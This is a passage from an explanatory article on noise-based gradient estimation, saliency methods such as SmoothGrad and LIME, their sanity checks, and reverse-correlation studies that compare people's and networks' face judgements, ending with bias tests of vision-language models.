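The outer product recovers the filter in every row because squares can't cancel. In the last row, f rises and falls so quickly that both noise averages fail to recover the filter. But squaring removes the sign, so the second and third rows look the same, although one function increases with |u| and the other decreases. No response-weighted average of stimuli can give this matrix, which requires the gradients themselves or at least two independent estimates of the gradient at the same input.

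### What noise costs

For a linear f with weights w, each noise sample contributes ε·(w·ε)/σ² to the estimate. These contributions average to w, but in d input dimensions each one is nearly perpendicular to w and has a length of about √d·|w|. The relative error after n samples is therefore about √(d/n).

The table shows what the gradient costs for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values:

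| Method | What it requires | Runs for a linear f | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | Access to the network's weights | One forward and one backward | None |
| Changing one value at a time | Numerical outputs | 150,529 | None |
| Averaging over noise | Numerical outputs, or labels with more samples | About 15 million | 10% |

For a smooth function with precise outputs, noise is thus the worst of the three methods. But if the function outputs only labels, changing one value at a time fails, because changing a single pixel rarely changes the label.

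The figure of 15 million samples also applies only if f(x) is zero or is subtracted from every output. If f(x) is ten times as large as the typical change due to noise, not subtracting it multiplies the number of samples needed by about a hundred. Another way to remove f(x) is to add each noise pattern to x once and subtract it once, then take half the difference between the two outputs.

Noise with fewer dimensions requires far fewer samples. If the noise has one value per colour in each cell of a 7 by 7 grid, d is 147 and the same precision takes 14,700 samples. The result is a coarse map with one total per cell and colour.

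With few inputs, noise can be more efficient than gradients. In the earlier example, f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x) at x = 0 with σ = 0.1, estimating the smoothed slope to within 0.1 takes about 5,000 gradients, because they vary so much, but only about 250 outputs. With 150,528 inputs, the factor of d would usually outweigh this advantage.

### SmoothGrad and LIME

A *saliency map* highlights the pixels that matter for a network's answer to one picture. The simplest is the gradient, but gradient maps are often speckled. SmoothGrad (2017) adds Gaussian noise to several copies of the picture, computes the gradient at each copy and averages the results.

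SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of one image, rather than averaging neighbouring pixels within a map. By Stein's identity, this average estimates the gradient of f_σ, the function f smoothed with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Because SmoothGrad computes the gradient at each copy exactly, it avoids most of the sampling error that arises when the gradient is estimated from the outputs of f alone. If f is linear, a single copy gives the exact gradient.

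Noise can push pixels outside the valid range. A perfectly black pixel gets a negative value half of the time, however weak the noise, and most pixels in an MNIST digit are black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these out-of-range values and puts the proportion of this noise at up to 12.62 per cent.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method designed to explain individual predictions of any classifier without using gradients. The original version removes random words from a text or greys out random patches of a picture, so it is closer to the masking methods than to Gaussian noise. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of non-zero weights, giving more influence to samples that resemble the original input.

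In one example, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which no one could have learned from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a variant called C-LIME. It adds Gaussian noise to the input, gives every sample equal weight and fits an ordinary linear formula without limiting the number of weights. They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree in expectation. With noise of covariance Σ, both converge to

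Σ⁻¹·cov(a, f(a))

where a is a noisy copy of the input. For C-LIME, this is the usual solution of a least-squares regression. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's identity. The factor Σ⁻¹ is the whitening step from reverse correlation, and with white noise the expression is simply E[ε·f(x + ε)]/σ².

The theorem is stated for any function, but it fails for hard labels. In the earlier example of a classifier that switches at zero, SmoothGrad gives 0 and C-LIME gives 0.35. The version of Stein's identity in the proof requires only that the derivative exist almost everywhere, which is not enough if f jumps. The theorem holds for smoothly varying class probabilities, which Agarwal and colleagues used in their experiments.

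They tested the result on simulated data with two features and on small networks that predict bankruptcies from 15 features and online purchases from 11. With 100 noisy copies, SmoothGrad and C-LIME already gave nearly the same weights. A photograph has far more features, and in the theoretical bounds the number of copies grows with the number of features, d. It grows only with the logarithm of d for SmoothGrad, but with d times that logarithm for C-LIME.

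Agarwal and colleagues also proved that the explanations change gradually from one input to a nearby one. They state that if no gradient is longer than M, the explanations of two inputs a distance δ apart differ by at most Mδ/(2σ). This limit is slightly too strict. For f(x) = |x| with M = 1 and σ = 1, the smoothed gradient changes near zero at a rate of 0.80, while the stated limit allows at most 0.5. The result holds with a larger constant, and more noise still makes explanations more stable. Stable explanations aren't necessarily accurate, since a method that gave every picture the same map would be perfectly stable.

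With a limited number of samples, the same input can get different explanations from one run to the next. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies random sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME and warns against overlooking it. An easy way to check for this variation is to repeat the procedure with new samples.

### Do the maps depend on the network?

An edge detector uses no network, yet it would produce much the same picture as a convincing saliency map that traces the outline of a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues therefore tested whether saliency maps change when the network does (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). They first replaced trained weights with random ones, working from the output towards the input. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. A map that reflects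 what a network has learned should change in both tests.

Gradient maps passed both tests. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each layer, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even with random weights.

In maps made by multiplying the gradient by the picture, the signs became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird remained visible because of the multiplication. The product is zero wherever a picture is black, so the map of a digit will resemble the digit even if the gradient is random.

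This failure raises doubts about Fu's reference maps, which came from guided backpropagation. The AlexNet maps are probably sound, because they matched the maps from occlusion, which uses no gradients.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that saliency methods that leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when a network's weights are randomized. It also suggested that random weights make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a map could change partly because it has become noisier.

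*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the random-weight test depends on the pictures used. If each picture contains one object on a plain background, a map that highlights the object will look right for almost any network. The study instead used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps for the trained networks differed visibly from their maps for a random network. These results give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

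Researchers still use the random-weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a *vision transformer*, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches. The maps changed greatly, and the study concludes that they show what the model really sees. That conclusion is too strong, because the test can rule out a method but cannot confirm one. A gradient map with shuffled pixels would pass just as easily, although it would point to the wrong places.

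Even a faithful map may not help the person who reads it. Fel and co-workers tested such maps with users and found them sufficient to reveal biases in simple cases but of little use in complex ones. One explanation they consider is that a map shows which parts of the input affect the network's output, but not what the network detects in those parts.

### When noise is worth its cost

The clearest case is a system where the experimenter can observe only the outputs. For example, a company may let people query a model without giving them its weights, so they can't run a backward pass. If each query costs money, 15 million queries are too expensive, and the experimenter has to settle for coarse noise or masks.

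Noise also works for systems that have no useful gradient, such as random forests or programs that combine a network with fixed rules. With LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. LIME took about ten minutes per picture for the Inception image network, so a backward pass is far more practical for that network.

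The remaining use is comparison with animals and people. Experimenters cannot run a backward pass through a brain, but they can show the same noise to a person and a network and analyse both sets of answers with the same formula. Comparing a person's classification image with a network's exact gradient would be less fair, because the classification image describes changes as large as the noise, while the gradient describes infinitely small ones. The two could therefore differ even if the person and the network used the same rule. Using identical noise removes this difference, except that the person's internal noise smooths the answers further. Experimenters can compensate by adding a similar amount of noise to the network's score before it chooses a label.

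## Randomly generated faces shown to networks and to people

People and networks can judge the same white noise, but it is a poor stimulus for studying how they recognise faces, because it almost never looks like a face and an average of its pixels shows a wide nose or a narrow jaw only as patches of light and dark. Some researchers therefore use a *generative model*, a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face. They choose the numbers at random, so every stimulus is a different but plausible face. They then average the numbers instead of the pixels, and the model turns the average into a picture of a face.

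*Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* lists three requirements for such faces: they should be free of prior assumptions, reflect the natural diversity of human faces, and allow precise control of each feature. The first requirement is hard to meet because a generator built from a collection of faces can only recombine what the collection contains. As with subspace reverse correlation, anything the generator can't produce will be missing from the result.

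The approach also works for moving faces. *Combining GAN with reverse correlation to construct personalized facial expressions* describes an experiment in which 15 Western and 15 East Asian observers sorted 4,800 random facial animations into six emotions. Reverse correlation then gave one typical expression per emotion for each group.

### Similarity to four colleagues

*Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used generated faces to compare people with networks. The generator, built from 3D scans of 357 faces, describes a face's shape by the positions of 4,735 points and its texture by its surface colours. To make a random face, it starts with the average face for a given sex, age and ethnicity, then adds random amounts of the patterns in which individual faces differ from that average.

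Fourteen people at the University of Glasgow judged the faces. On each trial they saw six, chose the one most like a particular colleague, and rated the similarity from 1 to 6. They worked from memory and completed 1,800 trials for each of four colleagues.

The researchers also trained five networks with the same basic structure on different tasks, using millions of generated pictures that included the four colleagues. For each pairing of participant and colleague, they fitted the ratings with a weighted sum of the activations in a network's most compressed layer. They did the same with the generator's own shape and texture numbers, then tested each formula on trials they had not used for fitting. The table gives their estimated probability that each network predicted the ratings better than the shape numbers did.

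| Network | What it learned to do | Probability of beating the shape numbers |
|---|---|---|
| View-invariant autoencoder | Draw the face from the front, whatever the angle of the picture | 75% |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruct the picture | 65% |
| Multi-task classifier | Name the face, its sex, age and expression, the viewpoint and so on | 0% |
| Identity classifier | Name the face | 0% |
| Triplet network | Give similar activations to pictures of the same face | 0% |

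The two autoencoders predicted the ratings about as well as the shape numbers did, and the other three networks did worse. Texture could not predict the ratings. The first 512 principal components of the pixels, a linear summary that requires no network, came surprisingly close to the autoencoders.

### Equal predictions from different features

Two models can predict a person's ratings equally well using different features. Suppose someone's rating of a face is the sum of its jaw width and nose length, which vary independently and by the same amount. One network responds only to jaw width and another only to nose length. Each network's predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, but the two networks' predictions are uncorrelated.

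Daube and colleagues therefore also measured *redundancy*, the information about the ratings that a network's predictions share with predictions from the 3D shape. It depends on whether the two sets of predictions match on individual trials. The networks that predicted people's ratings better also had more redundancy with shape, which suggests that they predicted better by representing the same shape features.

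Even perfect agreement on every trial would not show that a person and a model use the same feature if two features always vary together in the stimuli. For example, the person might judge the true width of the jaw while the model measures the distance between the edges of the face in the picture. These are almost the same in frontal views, and all the rated faces were frontal. Turning the head by 30 degrees would change the distance in the picture but not the width of the jaw.

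### Templates from people and networks

To recover a person's template of a colleague, Daube and colleagues took the face the person chose on each trial and calculated how the position of each point changed across these faces as the rating rose. This is the equivalent of an STA for graded answers. They added these changes to the average chosen face to get the template, adjusting the strength of the changes until the template produced the highest similarity. For a network, the fitted formula chose one of the six faces and rated it, and the rest of the calculation was the same.

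The view-invariant autoencoder's templates were the most similar to people's. The pixel components predicted the ratings almost as well as the autoencoders did, but their templates had larger errors than any network's. People's templates were closer to the scans of their colleagues than any network's were.

Fitting each formula to the same person's ratings guaranteed some resemblance between people and networks. The differences between networks are informative, but the templates don't show that, without this fitting, a network would judge faces as people do. The researchers tried to extract similarity ratings directly from the networks but failed.

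A further experiment tested the features on 12 new people. The researchers made faces in which the parts that the first group had remembered accurately had the colleague's real shape, at various strengths, and the rest was average. In other faces, the remembered parts were average and the rest had the real shape. The new participants recognised colleagues more often from the parts that reverse correlation had marked as important. The researchers also turned the heads by 30 degrees, aged the faces to 80 and changed their sex. Among the networks, the view-invariant autoencoder matched people's answers best overall. The pixel components failed on turned heads, but did slightly better than the view-invariant autoencoder on aged faces.

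### Photorealistic faces

A *generative adversarial network* can produce faces that look like photographs. It consists of a generator that makes pictures and a second network that tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. The best-known generator of faces, StyleGAN, converts a *latent*, a table of 18 by 512 numbers, into a picture. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* combined it with reverse correlation in 2022:

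1. Find the latents that reproduce 2,484 photographs of neutral faces.
2. Average ten of these latents at random and add a little Gaussian noise. Repeat this to make 300 faces.
3. Ask a participant to call each face "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" or "neither".
4. Average the latents in each group. Call the averages A, B and N.
5. Generate a picture from N + C·(A − B), where C sets the strength and may be negative.

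The difference A − B is a classification image made of latents instead of pixels. The aim was to obtain one for each person, because people disagree so much about trustworthiness. When 99 people rated 120 photographs, differences between faces on which everyone agreed accounted for about 60 per cent of the reliable variance in ratings of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4 per cent in ratings of trustworthiness.

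Ten participants provided usable data, five for trustworthiness and five for masculinity. At the extreme strengths, different people's latents correlated on average at 0.53 to 0.54 for trustworthiness and 0.82 to 0.84 for masculinity. This difference is consistent with the ratings of photographs, but it is based on very few people. Both figures may also be too high, because each latent includes N, which is close to the average face for everyone.

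### Random answers also produce a face

The generator would produce a convincing face from any set of answers, so the realism of these pictures is not evidence that they show what someone has in mind. Suppose a participant presses keys at random and calls 140 faces trustworthy, 140 untrustworthy and 20 neither. The length of A − B is then about 0.12 times a typical stimulus's distance from the average face. With C = 8, the largest strength the researchers recommend, it grows to 0.96 times that distance. The picture will then be about as distinctive as the faces in the experiment, though its distinctive features arose by chance. Pixel noise on a base face can also produce features by chance, but the pictures are grainy and so look less certain.

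The choice of faces also affects the result. When the researchers used too many smiling faces, the faces in the final pictures smiled too, so they switched to neutral photographs. Correlated features cause the same problem as correlated pixels, because A − B does not include whitening. If narrow jaws usually come with long hair in the stimuli, someone who judges femininity only by the jaw will get a "feminine" picture with long hair, even though hair played no part in the judgment.

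Several controls can show that a result reflects more than the generator:

- **Shuffled answers.** One can reassign a person's answers to the faces at random and recompute the template many times. For the Glasgow data, researchers compared each template with 1,000 shuffled versions to decide which parts of a face people had remembered accurately. This matters because the random faces already had the colleague's sex, age and ethnicity, so even random answers would give some resemblance.
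- **A known face.** The scans of the colleagues show what an accurate template should look like. Daube and colleagues also left the colleagues in question out of the collection from which they built the generator, so it had no record of their individual features.
- **Repeated testing.** Random answers will not agree from one test to the next.
- **Independent raters.** Other people can judge whether the pictures have the intended quality.

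Only the first, third and fourth are possible for trustworthiness, since no scan shows what a trustworthy face looks like to someone. The 2025 follow-up to the StyleGAN study used the last two. After excluding some participants, Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov's *Supporting Information for Individualized Models of Social Judgments and Context-Dependent Representations* reports average test-retest correlations of 0.61 to 0.87 for masculinity, 0.42 for trustworthiness and 0.29 for familiarity. Between C = −4 and C = 4, raters' judgments of masculinity rose by about 5 points along the masculinity directions, and their judgments of trustworthiness rose by about 1.7 points along the trustworthiness directions. Random answers would not produce such consistent changes, so the directions contain real information on average, though not necessarily for every person.

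It is harder to tell whether differences between people are real. Albohn and colleagues compared the directions A − B, which avoids the inflation from the shared average face. In their first study, people with inconsistent answers had unusual directions for masculinity but not for trustworthiness, which suggested that individual differences in trustworthiness were not simply noise. But in the second study, inconsistent people also had unusual directions for the judgements on which people disagree most (consistency and similarity to others had a correlation of 0.54), and the same was true for attractiveness in the third study (0.59). Some of the apparent differences between people are therefore probably noise.

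They also trained a new generator on 47,724 neutral faces so they could draw latents directly, without starting from photographs. Comparing results from two generators is a useful check, because a feature that appears with only one may come from that generator.

In *Reverse correlation images and real faces*, Ueda (2025) had participants memorise a face and then choose between pictures with pixel noise. Ueda used a face-recognition network to measure how similar the classification images were to the memorised face. The similarity became stable after about 200 trials. One group's average image resembled the face that group had memorised more than the other group's did, but the network could not always identify which face people had memorised.

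A direction in latent space is a list of numbers, so researchers can compare it with directions for other traits without recruiting new raters. Munupatrula, Albohn and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper-realistic reverse correlation of mental illness representations*, asked 420 people whether 300 generated faces looked like those of people with one of four mental illnesses. For all four illnesses, the direction computed from their answers pointed away from perceived health, trustworthiness and attractiveness, and towards masculinity. These four associations may not be separate stereotypes, since such traits tend to go together in faces. Participants' scores on a scale of stigmatising beliefs were not systematically related to their results.

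### Faces chosen to make models disagree

Random faces are inefficient for deciding between models that mostly agree. Suppose one model responds to a feature x₁ and another to x₁ + 0.3·x₂. If the features are independent and vary equally, the two models' responses have a correlation of 0.96, so any ratings that fit one model will nearly fit the other. A face with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −5 separates them, since the first model gives 1 and the second gives −0.5, but such a face would almost never come up by chance.

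In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for such stimuli. They trained six networks with the same architecture. Two learned to identify faces and two were autoencoders. In each pair, one was trained on synthetic faces and the other on photographs. The fifth network learned *inverse rendering*, recovering the generator's settings (such as shape, texture and lighting) from a picture. The sixth learned to classify objects.

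For each network, the researchers calculated how well a second copy, trained from a different random start, predicted the network's judgements of how different two faces are. They compared this with how well the best rival network predicted the same judgements. Starting from random faces, a program then adjusted the generator's numbers step by step to increase the gap between the two results, with limits to keep the pictures looking like faces.

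In total, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked, six pairs at a time. Half of the sets were random and half were "controversial", meaning optimised in this way. With random frontal faces, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted people's judgements. With controversial frontal faces, the two networks trained to identify or reconstruct synthetic faces did worse than the other four. When the two faces in a pair pointed in different directions, the inverse-rendering network's lead over the synthetic-face autoencoder was 0.07 with random pairs and 0.31 with controversial ones, measured on a transformed correlation scale.

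Random photorealistic faces were varied enough, without controversial faces, to show that the network trained to identify people in photographs best predicted judgements of such faces. Across all conditions, this network, the inverse-rendering network and the object classifier did equally well and better than the other three. All six were less accurate than the differences between participants would allow.

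Autoencoders did best in the Glasgow study but not in this one. The tasks differed in that the Glasgow participants compared faces with colleagues they knew. Guo and colleagues also fitted no weights to people's answers, whereas Daube and colleagues fitted hundreds for each person. Such a fit can find useful shape information in a network's activations even if the network gives it little weight. Both studies are compatible with people relying on 3D shape, which the inverse-rendering network learned to recover explicitly.

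Controversial faces can't replace random ones for every purpose. They show which of the candidate models is closest to people, but a feature that none of the models uses may never vary in an informative way. They also lack the symmetry that the theorem for the STA requires, so a simple average of the chosen faces would be biased. Random faces are better when researchers don't yet have good candidate models.

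### Vision-language models

*Vision-language models* process both pictures and text, so researchers can test them with the same questions as people. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024) used terms from social psychology to test CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. The researchers changed one attribute of a face at a time. Age, gender and race all affected the scores, which were most extreme for Black women. Facial expression affected the scores more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. Researchers who don't control for expression and lighting could therefore mistake their effects for bias about age.

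*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) gave models images of two people, both edited from the same photograph, and had them choose, for example, which person seemed more educated or which they would feel more comfortable asking for directions.

Changing chosen attributes one at a time gives a clear estimate of each effect, but only for attributes that the researchers thought to test. The choice between two pictures has the same form as the usual face task in reverse correlation, so researchers could instead show the model pairs of randomly generated faces, average the latents of the chosen faces, and subtract the average of the rejected ones. The wording of the question would affect what the result means. Under the 2026 prompt for perceived safety, the model has to approximate how people in society might judge others, so a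 template from those answers would describe the stereotypes that the model attributes to people, which may differ from the associations that affect its answers in ordinary use.
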